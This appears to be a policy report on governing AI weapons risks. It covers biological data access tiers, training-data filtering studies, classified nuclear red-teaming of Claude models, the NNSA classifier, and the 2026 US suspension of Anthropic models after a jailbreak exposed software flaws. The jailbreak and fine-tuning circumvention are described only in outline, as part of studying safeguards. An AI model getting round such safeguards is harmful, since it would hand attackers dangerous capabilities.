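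Scientists would have more protection against slow or arbitrary decisions than under classification. They would get an answer by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues added these safeguards because of NIH's experience with human genetic data, where committees can take months to decide on a request and researchers find it hard or impossible to appeal.

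The proposal sets no penalties, whereas leaking classified information can lead to prison. A funder could presumably withhold grants from people who broke the rules, but a law that covered private laboratories would need fines or some other punishment.

### Does withholding data limit a model?

Two well-known biological models suggest that a model often can't infer what its developers left out of the training data, even if it has learned the general patterns of biology. ESM3 designs proteins, and its developers trained versions of it with and without a large set of viral proteins. The version trained without them was much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but almost as good on other proteins.

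Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 commentary. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. When users asked it for the genomes of human viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. Pannu, who worked on the project, also calls its performance on the excluded viruses "effectively random". But the developers did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with that data.

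O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, made that comparison for models that learn from ordinary text. They trained several models from scratch on equal amounts of text, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For another, they filtered out every document that contained two or more terms from a list linked to biological threats, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

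The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a version where they could not compare the options, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. They showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

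Filtered models could still answer well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, which matters because many AI systems can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company that keeps control of its model could make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a sensitive database only for trusted users. Adding documents with deliberately false biology brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

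Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Aaron Maiwald is also an author of the data-levels proposal, so he has some stake in the answer. The team scored each model by how closely its predictions of the effects of mutations matched laboratory measurements, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This table shows how much the score rose from the smallest model to the largest:

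| Proteins tested | Trained on all data | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filtered models therefore missed most of the improvement on viruses and almost none of it elsewhere. But the harm to viral predictions was uneven, and in the largest model the team could be confident of a drop for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. The unfiltered model was best at modelling retroviruses, so performance had the most room to fall there.

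Removing only the proteins from human-infecting viruses took out 0.11% of the training entries. For a model with 650 million parameters, removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 42 times as many entries but had only about 1.6 times the effect on the model's skill at predicting viral proteins. Narrow filters mostly affected the families they removed. This supports a scheme that restricts selected families, but such a scheme would do little about the rest. The team trained each model only once and did not measure the ability to cause harm.

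Several teams have found that further training can restore abilities that filtering removed, so filtering alone cannot permanently protect a model that anyone can download. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling access to the data.

These experiments tested the effect of withholding sequences, proteins or text, so they are mainly relevant to level 1. They did not separately test the functional data that levels 3 and 4 would restrict most tightly. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data matter more, because a virus's genes alone are a poor guide to how it behaves in an animal. They acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, and that the levels would need revising if this works more generally.

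### Where ordinary biology ends

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, faced a similar sorting problem. They work mostly at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and wanted to test whether chatbots refuse dangerous questions without also refusing harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three sets:

| Set | Questions | Who should get answers |
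|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody in general use; perhaps specially vetted biosecurity staff who test models |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The middle set includes detailed questions about general methods for altering or measuring viruses, which vaccine researchers use too. The open set includes basic or widely known facts about dangerous subjects, so a chatbot can't pass the test by refusing every question that mentions a frightening virus. Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary as "a gradient, not a solid line". Each question went through three rounds of review and was included only if the reviewers agreed on it. This probably makes the sets more reliable, but it may hide how often specialists disagree.

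Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing dual-use rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, but their own data levels depend on what the data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. Levels 3 and 4 also overlap. A measurement of how a flu virus evades immunity could fall in either, depending on whether the variant is worse than known natural strains, which a scientist may not know before starting. They say that the definitions are preliminary and that the board should turn them into objective rules. Until it did, two careful laboratories could put the same data in different levels.

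### Objections and replies

Critics point out that much of the relevant data is already public. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, reports that some experts doubt excluding such data would do much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. The proposal would not restrict existing data, so its benefit depends on how much new experiments add. Pannu expects automated laboratories to produce far more of the most informative kinds of data, and thinks that even small barriers to anonymous downloading would help. The argument is stronger for functional data, much of which nobody has collected yet, than for the sequences of well-studied viruses.

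Disease surveillance depends on fast data sharing, as the WHO has stressed. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, considers how this would have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January, and companies were choosing vaccine designs before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the controls before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption would be faster, but the data could not be made secret again afterwards.

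The exemption might also come too late for some research. Pannu recalls that vaccine designers knew which coronavirus protein to target because of earlier work on SARS, a related virus. Some of that work might have been restricted when it was new, since no outbreak was under way. Approved researchers could still have used it, but unexpected discoveries sometimes come from people who had no obvious reason to request access.

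Scientists in poorer countries could find it harder to qualify, especially if their institutions lack accreditation or can't pay for secure computing. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, say that most high-level data comes from the United States, so many foreign scientists would have to apply to an American system. Some governments might retaliate. In 2007 Indonesia refused to send bird flu samples abroad because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform for small laboratories, with usage fees to cover its running costs. They expect other countries to adopt similar rules. Pannu argues that China has as much reason as the United States to prevent a pandemic, but that shared interest doesn't settle who would control the data.

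The restrictions would also burden scientists who do useful work on viruses. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another University of Virginia commentary, warns that promotion committees reward academics for releasing models openly and give little credit for controlled access. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI alignment methods, argues that tools for filtering training data can also suppress historical facts or political views. A narrow law on virus data would not authorise governments to do this, but it would make government control of training data more familiar.

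### Adoption

As of December 2026, no government or funder appears to have adopted the levels, and Maiwald and colleagues still described them as a proposal in October. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write the first rules if Congress is slow to act. The federal dual-use policy of July 2026 governs which experiments agencies may fund, but it does not sort the resulting data into access levels.

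Some American advisers mainly want to make biological data easier to use. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* emphasises the data's value for AI. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposes a national framework that would both connect scattered datasets and manage access to the risky ones. For now, developers decide for themselves what to leave out of their models, and Pannu suspects that the few laboratories with the most sensitive data already limit access to it informally.

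## Testing AI models for weapons knowledge when the answers are secret

Leaving dangerous data out of a model's training does not guarantee that the model can't produce dangerous information, so developers also test finished models. Secrecy makes this testing difficult for nuclear weapons. Testers without a security clearance cannot grade a model's answers, because only someone who knows how a modern warhead works can tell whether the model has described one correctly, and nearly everyone who knows has a clearance and is forbidden to reveal it.

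A tester with a security clearance can grade a model's answers but has trouble reporting the results. Telling the developer which answers were right would give away the secrets. Even a total score can reveal whether an answer is right if the developer changes one response and submits the test again. The questions are sensitive too, because an expert's questions often reveal what the expert knows. Since the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapon designs secret no matter who works them out, a good enough answer from a model might itself be Restricted Data.

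### OpenAI's test without secrets

AI developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, describing its tests and safeguards. The *o1 system card* (2024) says that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested its model o1 without using classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. It adds that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy.

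Nine specialists in nuclear and radiological threats talked to a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) They rated the risk of 42 conversations on a scale from Low to Critical. They first rated four conversations High, but other experts reviewed those four and lowered the ratings. OpenAI's system card does not give the reviewers' reasons. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium. Some of the specialists had worked in government, and any who had learned secrets there could not have used them to correct the model.

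Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also wrote two multiple-choice tests. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering. The other had 87 harder questions that required practical experience or extra calculation, and o1 scored 70% on it. Hecla could only use questions whose answers he could lawfully write down, so the tests measured o1's knowledge of the public part of the subject. OpenAI concluded that the finished model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but it repeated that this assessment was limited by what it could test, which left out most of what a reader would want to know.

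### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the government do the testing. In April 2024, experts at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) had run in a Top Secret environment before. Because Claude ran on secure government computers, the experts could include secrets in their questions without those questions ending up in a company's files.

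In October 2024 Joe Biden told the Energy Department to build a system for testing AI models quickly and regularly for nuclear risks, including tests that used Restricted Data. About a year later Marina Favaro, who oversees Anthropic's national security partnerships, said the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept testing successive Claude models in its own secure cloud, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED article.

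Neither the agency nor the company has published what the testers found, and Anthropic may not know much of it. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, the NNSA gave the company only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic therefore had to make its release decisions without seeing the full results of the most relevant test.

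### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, after more than a year of this testing, the NNSA and Anthropic announced a tool they could use in public. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic built it using a list of "nuclear risk indicators" from the NNSA, which are signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon and not about energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.

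Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. The agency supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate additional artificial ones, over 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. The two organizations then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

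The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the mistakes were missed concerning prompts, the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must equal 5.2% of the concerning share, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80.

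An error rate of 1% would matter a lot in real use, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag 999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. Anthropic does not say whether the final figures came from prompts it had not already used to adjust the classifier, which affects how far to trust them.

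When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real traffic, it raised some false alarms, such as flagging discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous-looking prompts and did not know it was running. These anecdotes are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no error rate for real conversations and did not say how many the classifier had flagged.

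The "96% accuracy" figure measures only how well the classifier recognises a type of conversation, not how safe Claude is. The classifier does not check whether Claude's answers are correct, which is probably why the government could help to build it. The indicators and prompts also remain undisclosed, with good reason, because outsiders would learn from them what officials worry about.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has worked on nuclear safety, told WIRED that the project proves little if Claude never saw nuclear secrets in training. A clean test, she argued, might then show only that the model had nothing to reveal, not that the testers had asked the right questions. Her criticism of the evidence is fair, but it would be a poor reason to stop testing, because the three young physicists in Livermore's 1960s experiment designed a credible bomb without having seen any secrets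 either.

### Nuclear risks in the cards of 2026

Anthropic offered its method to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a joint effort to study nuclear threats and safeguards, in which experts review everything before release because publications on the subject could themselves be hazardous. It is unclear whether any other company has built a similar classifier.

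In February 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The six months ended in August, and it is not publicly clear whether the partnership's nuclear testing continued.

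The companies have also given nuclear weapons less attention. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still had a heading that covered radiological and nuclear risks. On 24 February the company issued a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, and this version no longer included nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic does not explain the change in the policy, and suggest that the company may now think such risks are unlikely to end in catastrophe. In September Anthropic's system card for its Claude 5.1 models had thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons.

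OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it stopped formally tracking nuclear threats and made them a subject for research. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) focuses on cyberattacks and does not mention nuclear weapons.

A sensible argument for this is that a chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas many biological materials are much easier to get. But the companies have not published this argument in any detail, and the test results that would support or undermine it are secret.

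### Could a model be Restricted Data?

A company that stops tracking nuclear risks is still subject to the Atomic Energy Act. Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, argue that a model's output could be Restricted Data even if all the facts in it came from public sources, and that the weights (the parameters) of an openly released model could also be Restricted Data. On their reading, federal officials who suspected that a model was revealing nuclear secrets could subpoena its developer, and the government could ask a court to block a release. No court appears to have applied the Act to an AI model.

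Their argument starts from the *Progressive* ruling that a writer could create a secret by combining public facts. That ruling is not binding, and it concerned a combination that was new at the time. Howard Morland's article has been in libraries since 1979, so a model that repeats it reveals very little. A new combination would be more serious, but a developer without clearances probably would not recognise one.

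The developer also would not know whether the answer was right, because models can give wrong answers confidently. The Act covers "all data" on weapon design without saying that the data must be correct, so its wording might cover even a nonsensical design. In practice, a court would probably want evidence that the design was dangerous, and the government would have to present that evidence in secret, as it did in 1979.

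Intent is a harder obstacle. A model cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to prove that the developer or the user had the harmful intent, or at least the "reason to believe", that the Act's main offences require. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's own warnings might be enough to prove this. They cite Anthropic's October 2024 statement that it was "substantially closer" to models that pose real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

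This argument seems weak, because a company can warn that future models may be dangerous without having reason to believe that someone will misuse a particular answer. If a court accepted it, a company that tested its models and published its worries would be easier to convict than one that never tested them.

Whether weights contain information depends on how the model produces its answer. Models can sometimes recite passages from their training data word for word, and then it is reasonable to say that the weights hold the text. This is less reasonable when a model works out a design only after somebody asks for one, because until then there is no design to keep secret. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret, but nobody has an established way to separate those from the rest. If weights can become secret during training,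 a company could be keeping Restricted Data on ordinary computers, with uncleared staff, before anyone has tested the model.

Zhang and Henderson treat open and closed models differently. A company that keeps its weights private can filter what the model says, so they think only the model's outputs might be secret. Once a company has released the weights, users can remove the filters and nobody can take the model back. This difference matters in practice, but the Act's definition of Restricted Data does not depend on it. If the weights of an open model contain Restricted Data, so do the same weights on a company's private servers, just as a secret document is still secret when it is locked in a safe. Releasing the weights changes whether the company has communicated them to anyone.

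In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for some mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons, but the governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think federal law may already bar states from making such rules about nuclear information, because the Act has no clause that preserves state law on the subject.

They may be right, but the Supreme Court has not always read the Act so broadly. In 1984 it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding damages under Oklahoma law to the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium. A liability rule like the one in SB 1047 looks somewhat similar to the Oklahoma law. California's later law, SB 53, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report on risks, which interferes even less with federal control of nuclear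 secrets. The Act would not displace state rules on biology or chemistry.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to say clearly when a model might contain nuclear secrets, and to create a formal process for evaluating such models. A few large companies can talk to officials privately, but smaller ones may not know whom to call. Zhang and Henderson also concede that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, restricting information may be the wrong tool, and governments might do better to intervene at a later stage. That would presumably include guarding uranium and plutonium.

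### Harmless substitutes in biology and chemistry

Biology and chemistry have no born-secret law, but testers still face legal limits. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers who study how AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, could inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The risk is greatest in "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Researchers therefore often use "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making a medicine.

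To design such a study, researchers list the skills that the dangerous work would need and find a safe task that needs the same skills. They then randomly assign beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a model. If 4 out of 40 people succeed with the internet alone and 12 out of 40 succeed with the model, the model seems to have tripled the success rate on that task.

That does not mean the model would triple the number of people who could make a weapon. The researchers had to leave out the most dangerous steps, and those may be the hardest. The model may know more about a common laboratory bacterium than about a rare pathogen, or may refuse to discuss the pathogen. Real attackers would also have to obtain materials without being noticed, and they might work for months, while a volunteer works for days. Some of these differences make the proxy overstate the danger,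 and others make it understate it. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear which way current evaluations err overall.

Anthropic's September 2026 card describes a more elaborate substitute. The company wanted to know whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could stand in for rare experts, so it gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team had a biologist and a specialist in using AI models. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure.

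Anthropic concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. That is plausible, and asking about a defence made the exercise safe to describe in public. But there were only five teams, and they produced plans, not laboratory results. All of them used the model, so there was no comparison group, though seven of nine participants believed the task would have been impossible without it.

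The company also had experts ask the model about weapons directly and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Reviewers found some figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often. Readers can't see the conversations, so they can't judge which chemists were right.

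The wider evidence has similar gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that one recent uplift study found that AI helped substantially on proxy tasks, while earlier studies had found little or no help. Many of the studies were small, and they went out of date as models improved. Developers have studied chemical weapons less than biological ones, and they sometimes withhold results they consider too sensitive. Much of what governments know about how other states use AI for weapons is classified.

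### What outsiders can check

Agreement between a company and a government agency that a model is safe may be weaker evidence than it seems. If the company saw only the agency's summary, both are relying on the agency's judgment. Both may also want a good result. In July 2025, as Salem notes, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. The 2026 dispute suggests that an administration angry with a company could also announce a bad result that no outsider could check.

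Outsiders can confirm that an AI company and the government have an agreement, read the published scores, and notice when the company drops a risk from its policy. They can't find out whether the testers asked good questions, what the model answered, or whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

Secret testing seems likely to grow. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, signed new agreements with developers in May 2026. NIST (2026) says that the agreements support testing in classified environments, and that companies often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The office had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to ExecutiveGov. Nuclear security was on the list of subjects when NIST set up the interagency taskforce behind this work in 2024, but in 2026 officials named cybersecurity,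 biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus.

One partial remedy is to give independent experts security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for the government's classified tests of AI hacking skills, where the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and do not take developers' money. The same centres could review tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge. But because they depend on government contracts, they would be more independent of the companies than of the agencies. A better precedent is the National Research Council's 1996 committee on encryption, whose cleared members could tell the public how much the secret material mattered.

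Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of a risk report, but only if the company has removed a lot of text and the report covers a model far more capable than today's, one that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The reviewer assesses whether the missing text would change the report's conclusions. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" in all other cases.

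People without clearances can compare the system cards that AI companies publish about their models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety in Norway, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, but does not include tests of the models. Reviewers can notice a missing test this way, but not a wrong answer.

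Agencies could also publish more without revealing secrets. The NNSA could say how many experts tested a model, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and whether the developer corrected the problems they found. Announcing that a model had revealed a secret would be riskier, because people would then try to extract it, so the agency might have to wait until the developer had withdrawn or fixed the model. California's SB 53 already applies part of this idea to companies. A developer may remove text from its published safety documents to protect national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

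## Restricting AI models and AI research on national security grounds

By 2026 the most capable AI models could find software flaws and write working attacks on them better than most human specialists. The US government responded twice within ten days in June. Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show officials such models before releasing them. Then the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Neither step made AI research secret, but some people have proposed doing that, following the example of the Atomic Energy Act.

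### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

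A developer that takes part can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer helps officials choose these partners, which get the model before the public so that they can repair their own systems. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

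The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the secret criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Federal computers holding sensitive details of many companies' models would also attract hackers.

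The government writes its own tests, so they meet the ownership condition in the ordinary classification rules, and it did not need a new law to keep them secret. A company's own model and research generally do not meet that condition.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations, for defending software.

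Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the rule. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

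Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no details of the evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them.

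The two sides disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including some of its own much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions.

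Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks and that "it wasn't based on a phone call". He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with Anthropic's tests.

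The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with officials had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), and allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again. In the same letter, he exempted the foreign employees of both those partners and Anthropic. On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on Fable, and the public could use it again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

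By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI agreed, and released the model more widely on 9 July.

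### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets officials privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule. Kessler told the committee that such letters also do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence decisions normally require.

The letter cited two powers. One lets the Commerce Department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the first power is an odd basis for a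 worldwide ban, because it covers listed countries such as China and Russia, while the letter also applied to Canadians.

It's also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The deemed export rule covers only the "release" of controlled technology or source code, and a customer who types a question into Fable doesn't see the weights, only the answer. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, and the bill's supporters presumably thought it didn't already have that power.

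The government's best reply may be that users can extract part of the model through its answers. In "distillation", a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this legally unconvincing. The rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The department's case is stronger for employees who handle the weights directly, since the weights are the technology itself. So the letter probably had a better legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign engineers than its customers, though the engineers were best placed to fix the fault.

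On 23 June a legal technology company with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. In the *Progressive* case, the government similarly dropped its lawsuit before an appeals court had ruled.

Members of Congress objected too. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, describes the directive as "a significant new application" of export controls, one that raised questions for the whole industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. The appeals judges in *Bernstein* had raised a related worry about officials' discretion over encryption licences.

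### A threshold that outsiders cannot see

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and discussed it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the public still had not seen it in mid-October.

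Keeping the framework private goes further than Trump's order requires. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the tests but not the framework, and that many people had expected to read the details. The framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, security and the treatment of intellectual property while officials have a model. Foreign governments do not know whether they can qualify as trusted partners. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller companies outside the briefing did not know which models the rules covered.

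Secrecy makes it hard for developers to plan or to object. A developer may spend months training a model without knowing whether it will meet the threshold. Developers can ask, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that they will have little ability to challenge the answer, because the record is classified and the order sets no standard for the decision. The NSA also helps write the tests that its director applies. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because none exist and so nobody can assess whether an organisation qualifies.

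White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation and security, but officials declined to tell reporters why they would not release the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside comment.

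It is reasonable to keep the tests themselves secret, because the tests may reveal which kinds of attack the NSA finds difficult or already uses, and a developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. These reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality or to a general description of who can be a trusted partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the European Union gives its AI Office power to demand information and evaluate models under a published law. The office can still keep individual test questions private.

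The framework is also less voluntary than it looks. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order. A company that declined could receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by December the NSA was also trying to slow AI work that threatened encryption.

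The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* argues that the government has done too little. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supports both the order and the directive but says they miss models that companies use only internally. It estimates that these models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. Lutnick's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so foreign employees could have kept using a more capable successor. The institute suggests that companies give officials access to any model as soon as it beats their previous best, or at least report regularly on what such models can do. This would fix a weakness in a policy that depends on release dates, but it would also put more of the companies' most valuable work on government computers.

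### Proposals to classify the research

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, has said that Joe Biden's officials considered going further. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings that spring in which, he said, officials told him the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. The main evidence for this is his word and that of his business partner, Ben Horowitz. Andreessen had supported Trump in the election, so he had some reason to make Biden's officials sound heavy-handed. Even if he remembered the conversation correctly, a threat made in a meeting doesn't show that the officials had a plan to carry it out. They would also have needed Congress to pass a law, because nuclear secrecy is based on a statute and no statute makes privately funded mathematics secret.

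In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider the challenges such a statute would have to survive. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at MIRI, a group that wants to stop the development of AI more capable than people. They discuss two policies. Under "approval regulation", a company would need a licence to train a powerful model, release its weights or sell access to it. Under research classification, agencies could declare some kinds of AI research secret, even when private scientists did it. Publishing that research would carry penalties similar to those for leaking other classified information.

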